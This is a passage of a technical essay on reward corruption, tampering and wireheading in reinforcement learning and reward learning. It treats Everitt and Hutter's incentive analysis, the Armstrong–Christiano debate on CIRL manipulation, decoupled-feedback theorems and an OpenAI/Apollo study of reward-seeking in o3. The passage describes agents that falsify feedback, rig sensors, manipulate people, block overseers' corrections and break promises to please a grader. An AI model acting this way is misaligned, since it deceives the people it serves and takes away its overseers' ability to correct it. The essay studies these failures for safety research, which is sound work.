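
### Direct and indirect incentives

*The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) distinguishes between direct and indirect incentives to corrupt data. In its model, a reward predictor learns what the human wants from data she provides, and the agent looks for plans the predictor will score highly. The data may be her actions, as in CIRL, or her stated preferences.

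An agent has a direct incentive to corrupt the data if it prefers to do so because false data will raise the predictor's scores. Everitt and Hutter imagine a city that puts an AI in charge of its water, electricity and public funds. The AI uses a web form to learn what residents want, then discovers that it can fill in the form itself, and soon it is approving all its own actions. To define the incentive precisely, they compare two policies that lead to the same actions and observations with the same probabilities, and differ only in the data that reaches the predictor. If the agent values these policies differently, it has a direct incentive.

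In one of their examples, the predictor looks up the latest score on record, and the true reward is always below 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.9, a policy that leaves the records alone is worth less than 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. A policy that always enters a score of 1 for whatever the agent has just done is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so the agent prefers to falsify the records.

An indirect incentive is any other reason to follow a policy that corrupts the data. The household robot might go into the sunroom to water the plants, where glare distorts what it learns. Everitt and Hutter consider this dangerous mainly when the false data encourages the agent to repeat the behaviour. They describe an action that adds a false record to the data, giving the highest score for taking that action again. An agent that takes it once, even by accident, may keep taking it forever. Enough earlier records that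 score the action at zero may deter the agent, but Everitt and Hutter point out that one can always define a more corrupting action that also overwrites those records.

### Why a Bayesian agent cannot plan to change its own mind

Russell's argument is strongest for an agent that uses a single set of beliefs both to plan and to learn what the human wants. An example from the commenter jessicata, posted under Armstrong's post, shows why. An AI assigns a 40% probability to a person liking heroin. Giving it to her is worth 5 if she likes it and −5 if she doesn't, and withholding it is worth 0. Whether or not she has had the drug, she reports her preference correctly 80% of the time.

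The AI can work out in advance what her answer would do to its belief:

- The chance that she says yes is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44. The AI's belief that she likes heroin would then rise to 0.32/0.44, or about 0.73.
- The chance that she says no is 0.56. The belief would then fall to 0.08/0.56, or about 0.14.

The average of the two later beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.32 + 0.08 = 0.40, the same as the AI's initial belief. Giving her the drug straight away has an expected value of 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 5 = −1, and the AI learns nothing from doing so that it couldn't learn by asking. Asking first, and giving her the drug only if she says yes, has an expected value of 0.32 × 5 − 0.12 × 5 = 1.

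Now suppose the AI can rig its microphone so that it always hears a yes. It knows it would hear a yes whatever she wanted, so its belief would stay at 0.40. The best it could do is withhold the drug, which is worth 0. By rigging the microphone, it would therefore lose the 1 that an honest answer is worth.

The general rule, for any policy π and any data d that might result, is

Σ P(d | π) · P(Ṙ | d, π) = P(Ṙ)

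with the sum running over all possible data. Evidence may move the agent's belief either way, but the agent can't expect a move in a particular direction. The rule depends on the true reward Ṙ being a fact that the agent's actions don't change. Everitt and Hutter use this to prove that an agent with a single set of beliefs has no direct incentive to corrupt its data. They admit that the comparison in the proof is somewhat contrived, since an agent with better data would normally use it to act differently. Such an agent will generally prefer the more informative data, which often, though not always, means uncorrupted data.

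However, the average in this rule uses the agent's own probabilities, which may be inaccurate. Suppose the household robot thinks there is a 40% chance that its owner wants it in the sunroom. It also thinks there is a 10% chance, independent of her wishes, that a camera fault in the sunroom makes every gesture look like beckoning. If the camera works, the robot sees her beckon when she wants it there and wave it away when she doesn't.

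Before going in, the robot expects to see beckoning with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.46. If it sees beckoning, its belief that she wants it there will rise to 0.40/0.46, or about 0.87. If it sees her wave it away, its belief will fall to 0. The average is again 0.40, so the robot can't expect to raise its belief by going in. But if the camera is faulty and she doesn't want the robot there, the robot is certain to see beckoning, and its belief will rise to 0.87. Looking again won't help, because every explanation that remains possible predicts more beckoning. The robot therefore stays in the sunroom because of corrupt data, which is wireheading in the terms used here, even though the robot has no direct incentive to corrupt the data.

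### Three ways to use future data

Many practical systems keep the reward predictor separate from the agent that plans. The agent may then have information about the data that the predictor lacks. In the heroin example, suppose a separate predictor always treats the answer as 80% reliable, while the agent knows it has rigged the microphone. The agent can be sure that the predictor's belief will rise from 0.40 to 0.73, which raises the predicted value of giving the drug from −1 to about 2.3. The agent therefore now gains by rigging the microphone.

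Everitt and Hutter compare three ways for the agent to judge a plan, which differ in the data the predictor uses. The city's AI illustrates all three when it considers submitting thousands of false approvals.

With a stationary reward function, the predictor scores the plan using only the data it has already received. Later false approvals don't improve the score, so the agent has no direct incentive to submit them. But the agent's goal shifts whenever new data arrives, so it may keep abandoning its own plans. Everitt and Hutter compare it to someone who keeps making dental appointments and cancelling them at the last moment. An agent that foresees these shifts may try to stop them by blocking new data, perhaps by incapacitating the people who supply it. The guarantee therefore applies only to an agent that plans as if its goal would never change. Such an agent also can't account for corrections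 it expects. If it knows that people object to stealing but its predictor hasn't learned this yet, it may steal until they correct it.

With a dynamic reward function, the predictor judges the plan using the data that the agent expects to have by then, so the agent can allow for the residents' objections before they make them. But if the predictor trusts the web form, the false approvals will make the plan look excellent. One solution is to merge the predictor and the agent into a single Bayesian reasoner, but this often takes too much computation. Another is a corruption test, which allows a plan only if the agent expects the predictor's belief in every possible reward function to stay the same on average. The rigged microphone would fail this test because the agent expects the predictor's belief to rise from 0.40 to 0.73. The test can be too strict, since an agent that can predict everything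 its predictor will learn may find that no plan passes.

With a counterfactual reward function, the predictor uses the data that would have arrived if the agent had followed some fixed default policy. The city's AI would estimate what residents would have written on the form if it had run the utilities as before. That data wouldn't include its false approvals, so it gains nothing from them, and its goal doesn't shift as real data comes in. But the agent has to simulate a second history, and it can't ask the residents a specific question and use the reply. It gets the relevant information only if the default policy would have produced it.

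None of these methods removes indirect incentives. If false data has already reached the predictor, a stationary reward function will use it uncorrected. A single Bayesian reasoner will also err if, as in the sunroom, it has no uncorrupted evidence to compare with the corrupt data.

### Armstrong's objection and Christiano's reply

Armstrong argued that a CIRL agent would have an incentive to manipulate what it learns. If it can predict and influence people, it can get them to confirm, in words or actions, that they want whatever is easiest for it to provide.

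Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied in the comments that only a very odd implementation would produce this behaviour. In the usual Bayesian design, a person's preferences are fixed before the agent first acts, and what she says is an effect of those preferences. Suppose the designers wrongly assume that people always report their preferences accurately. The agent then believes that it can't influence what she says, so it has no reason to try. If it recognises its influence over her words, it will stop treating them as good evidence. Christiano could see only two ways to get the manipulation that Armstrong described. Designers would have to write the rule for updating beliefs by hand instead of deriving it from a model of the person, or let her preferences depend on what the agent does.

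The system with a separate, naive predictor is an example of this kind. jessicata suggested that Armstrong might have something like it in mind, and added that nobody had proposed it as a good way to learn human values. Armstrong answered that he meant something else. If the agent assumes that people are always rational, and correctly predicts that a woman forced to take heroin will want more, it may infer that she likes heroin when someone forces it on her and dislikes it otherwise. That would make her behaviour rational in both cases. By the same reasoning, if she says at gunpoint that she is perfectly happy, the agent will conclude that she enjoys being threatened.

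Armstrong's follow-up post, *Biased reward-learning in CIRL*, presents this as a game. The robot may first manipulate the human, for example by drugging her or feeding her effective propaganda. She then pursues one goal if manipulated and another if not. The robot may interpret this whole pattern as a single fixed preference that she had all along. In theory it is then only learning about her, but in practice it decides which goal she will have. If it expects a reward of 9 for serving the manipulated human's goal and 4 for serving the other, it will manipulate her. Armstrong notes that the standard CIRL reward can't express such a preference because it depends only on the current state and actions, so designers would have to let rewards depend on the whole history.

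Christiano's reply shows that a Bayesian agent won't try to push its own beliefs in a convenient direction. The agent in Armstrong's later examples doesn't try to do this, but it still manipulates the person, because its faulty model of people leads it to mistakenly believe that manipulating her gives her what she wants. Christiano agreed that it would be very difficult to specify how a person's behaviour depends on her preferences, and he doubted that anyone would manage it.

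### Reward tampering and causal diagrams

Everitt and Hutter have since replaced their 2018 report with a paper that first appeared in 2019. In the 2021 version, *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues ask when an agent has an instrumental goal to tamper with the process that produces its reward, meaning that it would tamper as a means to more reward. Tampering includes rewriting the reward function or interfering with the feedback that trains it. It doesn't include exploiting a badly written reward function without changing it, as the boat in the lagoon did.

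They draw each problem as a causal influence diagram. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the rewards it tries to maximise and circles for everything else. Arrows show what can affect what. An agent can have an instrumental goal to influence something only if a chain of arrows leads from one of its decisions, through that thing, to a reward. Such a chain shows that the goal is possible, but not that the agent has it.

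Their running example is a grid where the agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants only diamonds, but the reward function starts out favouring rocks, and the user corrects it if the agent passes by. The agent can also change the reward function by stepping on certain tiles. The 2018 methods reappear here, some of them under new names:

| Agent | Behaviour in the grid |
|---|---|
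| Ordinary RL agent | Changes the reward function to favour both rocks and diamonds, then collects both |
| Stationary, foresees changes to its goal | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Stationary, plans as if its goal won't change | Neither avoids the user nor tampers, and collects diamonds |
| Counterfactual, with a default policy of visiting the user | Predicts the user's correction and adopts it as its goal |
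| Single Bayesian reasoner, knows it can trust the user | Visits the user as soon as possible, then pursues the right goal |

Everitt and colleagues now call both the single Bayesian reasoner and CIRL "direct learning". In the diagram for these agents, every chain from the user's data to a reward passes through one of the agent's later decisions. The data can therefore affect reward only by helping the agent decide, so the agent's only instrumental goal is to make the data more informative about the true reward. This is a more exact version of Russell's argument, with two explicit assumptions. The data must not directly change the state of the world or the rewards, and the user's preferences must not carry information about how the world works.

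Even an agent that wants better information can do harm, and the 2021 paper gives the example of one that forcefully interrogates its user. A larger difficulty is that direct learning depends heavily on the likelihood function, the rule that gives the probability of each piece of data given what the user wants. The agent can't learn this rule from experience because it never observes the true reward, so a designer has to supply it. As Everitt and colleagues point out, CIRL's usual rule, that people act more or less rationally, doesn't describe data that the agent has tampered with. It doesn't allow for a faulty camera either, so with this rule alone the robot's belief in the sunroom would go to 1 instead of 0.87.

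The 2021 paper treats tampering with the inputs to the reward function as a separate problem. In a second grid, the agent can add fake diamonds to what it sees. One remedy is to base the reward on what the agent believes about the world rather than on its latest image. An agent that remembers adding the fake diamonds knows that they aren't real. This works only if the agent's observations sometimes reveal the truth, as they do in the grid, where the agent starts with a clear view and can restore it. A robot whose camera has always failed in the sunroom doesn't meet this condition there, because it has never had a clear view of its owner in that room.

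### Whether trained models pursue approval or the intended goal

All these arguments start from an agent whose designers have chosen its objective. Developers of language models have less control. They reward a model for answers that a grader approves, but they can't be sure what goal it learns. It may pursue the goal the developers intended or the approval itself, which would make it more like an RL agent. These goals are hard to tell apart because they lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

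In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) from OpenAI and Apollo Research found a way to separate them. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader prefers a certain style of code while the company's leadership prefers the opposite, and the other learned the reverse. They measured reward-seeking by how much more often the model used a style when it believed that the grader, rather than the leadership, preferred it. The two preferences have to conflict because a model that knows only the grader's preference might assume that users share it, and follow it for their sake.

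They applied this to several stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. At later stages the model sided with the grader more, while its choices between other authorities changed comparatively little. The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gives figures for a test in which the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a tool and then needs that tool to finish its task. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finished tasks, and 24% when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For a late version the figures were 87% and 9%, so the effect of the belief about the grader grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

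The method probably measures what it should. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whether the researchers had trained a model to please users, the grader or the company's leadership. A model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat for reward also sided with the grader far more than the original did, with the gap rising from 33 to 86 points. Højmark and colleagues limit their conclusions to the settings they tested, which were mostly coding tasks, and the trend was stronger in some tests than in others. The tests measured whose preferences a model follows, but didn't give it a way to corrupt the grader's evidence.

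Still, the late o3 version often treated approval as something to pursue, so developers can't assume that a model trained on rewards will use them only as evidence. Training on a wider range of tasks may not solve this, because a model that correctly guesses what the grader will reward earns the same reward as one that shares the developers' goal, so training does not correct it.

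## When does checking one situation against another reveal the true reward?

An agent can correct a false reading only if it has other evidence that conflicts with it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the household robot learns the shower's reward only by standing in the shower, so all its evidence about that reward comes from the broken sensor. Everitt and colleagues (2017) call such states self-observing. They propose letting the agent learn about each state while it is in other states.

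### Decoupled feedback

The paper's name for such evidence is decoupled feedback. In place of a single observed reward function R̂, the model has one for each state that the agent might be in:

⟨S, A, R, T, Ṙ, {R̂ₛ}⟩

When the agent is in state s, it sees a pair (s′, R̂ₛ(s′)), where s′ is a state picked at random and R̂ₛ(s′) is the reward that s′ appears to have from s. If the agent can't observe the reward of s′ from s, the second entry is a blank, written #. In the kitchen, for example, the robot might see (shower, 0), then (hall, 0.5), then (sunroom, #). Corruption is now any mismatch between R̂ₛ(s′) and the true reward Ṙ(s′).

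An observation graph shows which of these observations are possible. It has a dot for each state and an arrow from s to s′ whenever R̂ₛ(s′) is not blank. In ordinary reinforcement learning, each dot has one arrow, which loops back to the same dot. With decoupled feedback, arrows also run between different dots. The number of arrows ending at a state is the number of states from which the agent can check that state's reward.

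Observing each state's reward from several states is not enough on its own, because all the readings might be wrong in a consistent way. The No Free Lunch theorem still applies, so Everitt and colleagues again assume limited corruption, with safe states and at most q corrupt ones. A state now counts as corrupt if any reading the agent takes there is wrong, whichever state the reading is about. The shower is corrupt because the robot gets a wrong reading while standing in it, but the robot may still get a correct reading of the shower's reward from the kitchen.

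### Two states and at most one fault

The paper's smallest example has two states, s₁ and s₂, and rewards of either 0 or 1. The agent knows that at most one state is corrupt, so q = 1. An ordinary RL agent reads 0 for s₁ while in s₁, and 1 for s₂ while in s₂. An agent with decoupled feedback reads 0 for s₁ and 1 for s₂ in both states. The table lists the four possible true reward functions and the states that would have to be corrupt to produce these readings.

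| True reward of s₁, s₂ | Corrupt states needed, ordinary RL | Corrupt states needed, decoupled feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | s₂ | s₁ and s₂ |
| 0, 1 | none | none |
| 1, 0 | s₁ and s₂ | s₁ and s₂ |
| 1, 1 | s₁ | s₁ and s₂ |

The RL agent can rule out only the third row, so three reward functions remain possible. With decoupled feedback, every row except the second requires two corrupt states, but the limit is one, so the agent can be certain that the true rewards are 0 and 1.

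The same test works for any number of states. A candidate reward function remains possible if it conflicts with readings from at most q states, none of which is a safe state.

### Theorem 19 and the majority vote

Theorem 19 gives a condition under which this test always leaves only the true reward function. The agent must be able to reach every state from every other, and each state s′ must meet at least one of two requirements:

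- The agent can observe the reward of s′ from a safe state.
- The agent can observe the reward of s′ from more than 2q states.

If so, there is a policy that learns the whole true reward function in a finite expected number of steps.

A reading of s′ from a safe state is correct by assumption. If there is no such reading, let n be the number of states from which the agent can observe s′, with n > 2q. At most q of the n readings are wrong, so at least n − q, which is more than q, are right and equal Ṙ(s′). Any false value appears at most q times, so a majority vote gives the true reward. The agent only has to keep moving until it has observed each state's reward from every state that allows it.

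Suppose that at most one state is corrupt (q = 1) and that the robot observes the shower's reward as 1 from the shower, 0 from the kitchen and 0 from the hall. If the true reward were 1, both the kitchen and the hall would be corrupt, so the true reward must be 0. If the robot can't observe the shower's reward from the hall, it has one reading of 1 and one of 0, and either could be false. It then has to rely on its prior, like the CR agent in Theorem 16.

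In ordinary reinforcement learning, n is always 1, so the condition holds only if q = 0 or every state is safe. A CIRL agent does somewhat better, because a person's actions also carry information about the states they lead to.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the two-state example, each reward had only two observers, which is not more than 2q, yet the agent learned the true rewards because the readings agreed. It also helps if faulty states give different false values. With q = 2 and four readings of 0, 0, 1 and 0.7, the true reward must be 0, because any other value would require more than two faults.

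Designers can't count on such luck, however. Suppose the agent can observe s′ from 2q states or fewer, none of them safe. These states can be split into two groups of at most q, with readings of 0 in one group and 1 in the other. Either group could be the corrupt one, and if all other readings are correct, no further observation will show which. If the designers can't rule out any pattern of q faults, they need the full condition.

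Everitt and colleagues remark that the agent could manage with slightly weaker conditions by working out which states are corrupt and then ignoring them. For instance, the robot might read the pantry's reward as 0.5 in the kitchen, 0.5 in the hall and 1 in the shower. With q = 1, the shower must be the corrupt state, so the kitchen's reading of 0 for the shower is sound and breaks the earlier tie. This works only because the robot misreads the pantry's reward in the shower, as well as the shower's own. If it misread only the shower's own reward, the pantry readings would all agree and wouldn't show which state was corrupt.

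The safe-state requirement is much easier to meet, since one reading from a safe state outweighs any number from risky ones. But the proof assumes that the agent draws the right conclusion from that reading. In Nik Khah's button game, a verified record serves as the safe state. A record from either of the first two rounds after the possible change is conclusive, but Qwen2.5-72B was less likely to clear an honest scorekeeper when the record concerned the second round instead of the first. The difference was about 35 percentage points when nothing had changed.

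### How long the learning takes

The proof also gives an upper bound on the expected learning time:

N = 4D · |A|^(2D) · |S|³

Here |A| is the number of actions, |S| is the number of states, and D is the environment's diameter, the average number of steps the best route takes between the two states that are hardest to get between. For 5 states, 2 actions and a diameter of 2, the bound is 4 × 2 × 2⁴ × 5³ = 16,000 steps.

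The agent in the proof chooses its actions at random. The best route to a particular state takes at most 2 steps on average, so at least half the time it takes no more than 4. The agent picks the same four actions by chance with probability 1/16, so it reaches the state within any four steps with probability at least 1/32, and the expected wait is at most 32 × 4 = 128 steps. On each visit, the agent sees the reward of one of the five states at random, so seeing a particular one takes five visits on average, or at most 640 steps. There are 25 pairs of visited and observed states, so covering them all takes at most 25 × 640 = 16,000 steps on average.

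This is far more than a sensible agent would need. The calculation adds up the waiting times as if the agent looked for one pair at a time, but a single walk collects many pairs. It also ignores random walks that reach the state by another route. An agent that already knew where its actions led would need about 57 visits to see every pair, with each visit taking at most three steps on average, so it would finish in fewer than 200 steps. The bound grows very fast with distance, and doubling the diameter to 4 raises it to 512,000. A loose bound is enough because the theorem requires only a finite number.

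### Theorem 20 and vanishing regret

Knowing the true reward doesn't guarantee earning it, because the agent also has to learn where its actions lead. Theorem 20 covers this second task. Under the conditions of Theorem 19, the CR agent's average regret per step falls to zero over time. (In the conference version, Everitt and colleagues number this result Theorem 19.)

The proof compares the CR agent with a policy that explores at random until it has found the true reward, then runs UCRL2, an existing learning algorithm for MDPs without corruption, with that reward. Exploration adds at most N to the regret, since no step can lose more than 1. UCRL2's expected regret is at most a constant times D|S|√(t|A| log t), plus √t for the small chance that it fails. All these terms grow more slowly than t. In the example above, exploration adds an average of at most 0.16 per step to the regret over 100,000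 steps, and at most 0.016 over a million.

The CR agent need not follow this policy, but it picks whichever policy has the highest expected true reward under its prior b. Its expected regret therefore can't be higher than that of the comparison policy. If B(t) is the bound on the latter, then for every environment μ in the class

b(μ) · Reg(μ, CR agent) ≤ B(t)

Dividing by b(μ) and by t gives an average regret that goes to zero. The prior still affects how fast this happens, since the guarantee is 1,000 times weaker in an environment to which the agent initially gave a probability of one in a thousand. In Theorem 16, the prior permanently determined the outcome. The CR agent has the same objective in both theorems, so the difference comes entirely from its evidence.

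### A wrong or unknown limit on the number of faults

Both theorems take q as given. If the designers set it too low, the agent can become certain of something false. Suppose they choose q = 1, but both the shower and the hall are corrupt and the robot reads 1 for the shower in each. Two of the three readings then agree on the false value, and the robot concludes that the kitchen is faulty. Setting q too high avoids this error but requires more observers. With q = 5, for example, a state that the agent can't observe from a safe state needs at least 11 observers.

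An agent can sometimes discover that q is too low, because no reward function fits its readings with so few faults. It can't discover this if the faults agree. *ALIVE* (2026), a paper on learning from several sources of labels, puts a number on the problem. Let p be how often a source disagrees with the majority, e how often it is actually wrong, and w how often the majority is wrong. Then

|p − e| ≤ w

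Disagreement with the majority measures error exactly if the majority is always right. But a correct source can look like the only bad one when the majority is often wrong, and sources that all make the same error won't disagree.

If the amount of corruption is unknown, even unlimited data may not be enough. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) proves this for a learner that watches an expert through a noisy channel. Suppose a robot sees its owner choose tea on 70% of mornings and coffee on 30%. She may always choose tea, with noise turning 30% of the observations into coffee, or she may really choose coffee 30% of the time. Watching more mornings won't show which explanation is right. Some recent work therefore assumes a known limit on corruption. In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026), an adversary may reverse human judgements, but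 only up to a number the learner knows.

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, do without such a number by learning how far to trust each source. Their learner receives comparisons from several experts and fits a reward R together with a trust value αₖ for each expert k:

P(expert k prefers i to j) = σ(αₖ · (R(i) − R(j)))

The function σ converts any number into a probability. An expert who is usually right gets a positive α, one who answers at random gets an α near zero, and one who is reliably wrong gets a negative α, so the learner reverses that expert's answers before using them. The experts don't need to judge the same pairs, as long as their comparisons overlap enough to link them.

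But reversing the sign of R and of every α leaves the probabilities unchanged. This is the mirror image from the No Free Lunch theorem, with good and bad exchanged and the honest experts now counted as liars. Hosseini and colleagues resolve the ambiguity by assuming that reliable experts outnumber adversarial ones. In synthetic tests that met this condition, their method chose the correct sign about 99% of the time. The designers no longer need to know q, but they still need to know that most of the experts who answer consistently are reliable rather than adversarial.

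### Faults that depend on what the agent observes

The limit on corrupt states is plausible for sensor faults because a broken sensor affects the agent's readings in one place. It is much less plausible if the error belongs to the state being evaluated, as with the scoring rule that overrates the lagoon in the boat race. Every state is then corrupt, and a majority vote confirms the error. A scratched camera lens that the robot carries from room to room can also corrupt every state.

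If the fault is independent of what the agent asks about, the agent may not need a limit on the number of corrupt states. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) has the agent take one action while asking a person to rate another. The agent draws the two actions independently from the same policy. The rating reaches the agent with an added error, whose size depends on the state the agent has just entered but not on which action it asked about.

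Suppose a robot can either clean or press a button that adds 10 to the next rating it receives. Its owner rates cleaning 1 and pressing the button 0. If the robot receives ratings of the action it takes, it sees 1 for cleaning and 10 for pressing, so it learns to press. If it instead takes each action half the time, and chooses which action to ask about independently of which one it takes, the button adds 5 on average to the ratings of both. Cleaning then averages 6 and pressing averages 5, so the difference is 1, the same as in the owner's true ratings.

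Uesato and colleagues prove that the robot's policy changes, on average, as it would without corruption, and that a version of Q-learning converges to the correct differences between ratings. They then tested their agents in a simulated 3D world, where an agent collected apples and could corrupt its feedback by moving the blocks that stored it. A standard RL agent tampered in 78% of episodes. Among agents trained by adjusting the policy directly, the one that learned from ratings of its own actions tampered in 18%, and the decoupled one in 6%. An agent trained on the true reward also disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes, so the decoupled agent showed no sign of moving them to corrupt its feedback. The decoupled Q-learning agent tampered in 12%. Each figure is an average of only two training runs.

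This result doesn't cover the shower, because the sensor there replaces every reading with 1, erasing the differences the method relies on. It also doesn't cover a fault that raises the rating of one particular action. The method needs a person who can judge an action's long-term consequences, because the agent considers only the next rating.

### Unknown location, changing faults and endless states

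To count votes correctly, the agent has to know where it took each reading. If the robot sometimes believes it is in the kitchen or the hall when it is really in the shower, it may record the shower's false reading under all three rooms, so one corrupt state counts as three votes. More than 2q recorded observers then no longer guarantee a correct majority, and Theorem 19 fails. Theorem 20 also fails, because its proof relies on the agent first learning the true reward.

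Faults that change over time cause a similar problem. If a single fault moves around the house with the robot, only one room is corrupt at any moment, but the robot may get a false reading in every room it visits. For the vote to work, q would have to cover every state that was corrupt when the agent took a reading there. If the agent's own actions can cause faults, that number may have no useful limit.

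With infinitely many states, the vote is still correct for any state that the agent has observed from more than 2q others. But the agent is no longer guaranteed to learn the whole reward function in finite time, because it can never visit every state. The proof of the regret guarantee no longer applies either. The agent would have to generalise from the states it has checked to those it hasn't, and the paper doesn't establish what observation graph that would require. Even a house with finitely many states can be too large in practice, because |S|³ is already 10¹⁸ for a million states.

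### Asking an advisor who avoids the faults

Random exploration is safe only if no mistake is permanent. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, drops this assumption by letting the agent hand over any decision to an advisor. The advisor must never step into a trap and must have at least a small chance of taking the best action. Kosoy proves that the agent's average loss then goes to zero as it plans further ahead, and that it needs the advisor only rarely. However, the agent knows the reward function from the start, and nothing corrupts that function.

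Two of Kosoy's earlier posts, from 2017, do allow corruption. In *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which Kosoy regards as a special case of CIRL, only the advisor knows the reward, and after corruption the advice may be meaningless. Corruption is an event that can depend on everything that has happened so far, including the agent's own actions, so faults can change over time. The theorem also applies beyond finite MDPs and doesn't limit how many situations are corrupt. It instead assumes that the advisor avoids corruption as strongly as if the agent would act as badly as possible forever afterwards. The advisor may make mistakes, but it must be more likely to choose the best action than any other.

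*Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* makes weaker assumptions about the advisor. It returns to finite MDPs and lets the agent see the reward directly, but in corrupt states both the reward signal and the advice may be wrong. While the situation is still uncorrupted, the advisor must avoid corruption and catastrophic mistakes and have some chance of choosing a nearly optimal action.

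In these results, the agent relies on avoidance instead of cross-checking. The household robot would stay out of the shower because its owner never sends it there, and it could do well without learning what the shower is worth. It might also never find a good room that its owner happens to avoid. The owner must also know where the faults are, or at least act as if she did. Kosoy considers this requirement unrealistic for people because it assumes an advisor who can already avoid any catastrophe.

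## How much cross-checking does watching a human provide?

By Theorem 19, an agent can correct a faulty state if it can observe each state's reward from enough other states. A robot that watches its owner gets evidence about a room's reward wherever her behaviour depends on that reward. The number of such places depends on what her actions reveal and where she can go.

### What one action reveals

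Suppose the owner is in the hall and walks into the kitchen instead of the sunroom. The inequality Ng and Russell derived for IRL implies that the kitchen and what she can do from there are worth at least as much to her as the sunroom and what she can do from there.

Her choice therefore gives the robot evidence about the rooms she could have gone to, but little about the hall itself. It also shows only that she prefers the kitchen to the other rooms, since she would walk the same way whether she liked it slightly better or far better.

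In the observation graph, the hall therefore has arrows to the kitchen and the sunroom, which it lacks in ordinary reinforcement learning. However, the robot sees only what the owner does in the current state. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the robot essentially learns only about states she can reach from there in a few steps. They expect that in many settings the robot will be able to learn about each state from fewer than 2q states, but the theorem requires more than 2q.

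The paper's conclusions call CIRL "a borderline case", but its summary table lists the CR agent as failing when it learns through CIRL, because the true reward is expected to be unlearnable in most realistic contexts. A footnote adds that CIRL may be less vulnerable than RL, since trapping a CIRL agent took a much more elaborate construction. These statements are compatible if CIRL passes the test in some environments and fails it in others. The expectation that it will usually fail rests on informal reasoning about nearby states, which a small example can test.

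### A corridor of five rooms

In the example, which is not from the paper, five rooms lie in a row, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. Rooms 1 to 4 are each worth 0.5 to the owner, and the robot knows this. Room 5 is worth either 1 or 0, and only the owner knows which. The owner moves only when she gains by it, and the robot follows her and watches. At most one room distorts what the robot sees, so q = 1.

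If room 5 is worth 1, she walks right from each of the other four rooms and stays when she gets there. If it is worth 0, she stays where she is in rooms 1 to 4 and leaves room 5. Her behaviour in rooms 1 to 4 therefore gives the robot four viewpoints on room 5, enough for the correct ones to outnumber the false one if a single room is corrupt. Her behaviour in room 5 provides a fifth. Room 1 is as useful a viewpoint as room 4, although it is four steps away, so distance alone doesn't limit what the robot can learn.

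Now suppose a barrier separates rooms 3 and 4. The owner may start the day on either side but can't cross. In rooms 1 to 3 she stays put whatever room 5 is worth, because she can't get there, so the robot can learn about room 5 only by watching her in rooms 4 and 5. Suppose room 5 is worth 0 and glare there makes her appear to stay when she is leaving. In room 4 the robot sees her keep away from room 5, but in room 5 it sees her stay. Either room could be the faulty one, so the vote is tied and the robot has to fall back on its prior.

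The barrier has this effect even if the robot can roll underneath it. The robot can then reach every state, as Theorem 19 requires, but the human's choices depend on room 5 in too few places.

### What behaviour leaves open even with perfect sensors

Even a robot with no faults would not learn the whole reward function. Suppose the five rooms are worth either 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, or 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1. Without the barrier, the owner walks right in both cases. The difference matters if the robot must choose between taking her to room 4 for certain and using a lift that stops at room 1 or room 5 with equal probability. The lift is better under the first set of values (0.5 against 0), but room 4 is better under the second (0.9 against 0.8).

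A person who sometimes makes mistakes reveals more, because she makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. The frequency of her errors then shows how strongly she prefers one option. Even so, *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that expert behaviour alone determines the reward only up to a "state-dependent potential". *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) gives the formula for such a change, known as potential shaping:

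R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here Φ can assign any number to each state, and γ is the discount factor. The change adds a room's Φ to the owner's reward when she enters the room and subtracts it when she leaves, with γ allowing for the delay between the two. Over a long walk these terms cancel, except for the Φ subtracted when she leaves the room where she started. That amount is the same whatever she does next, so it can't affect her choices, and watching them can't reveal it.

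Other changes to the reward are also invisible in her behaviour. If a door leads to one of two rooms with equal probability, it makes no difference to her whether the reward is 1 for one room and 0 for the other, or 0.5 for both. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) groups together all changes that leave the expected reward the same. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds changes to the reward for events that never happen when she acts optimally, since her behaviour can't show how she values them.

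Some of this ambiguity disappears if the robot can watch her under different conditions. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves that if a person chooses somewhat randomly, observing her in two sufficiently different environments is enough to recover her reward up to a constant. Observing her under two different discount factors also suffices. The paper also gives conditions for recovering rewards that don't depend on the action, as in a CRMDP. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a test for exactly when the behaviour of experts with different discount factors or environments determines the reward up to a constant.

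The learner can also choose the environments. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016), the learner sets where each action leads and then watches what the person does. A few such experiments are enough to learn everything about the reward that behaviour can reveal.

Removing the barrier in the corridor is an experiment of this kind, and it turns rooms 1 to 3 into viewpoints on room 5. But these results assume the robot observes behaviour correctly, and a new layout doesn't repair a camera fault. If glare distorts everything the robot sees in room 5, watching the owner there under ten different layouts still counts as one viewpoint.

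### Why the majority vote doesn't carry over

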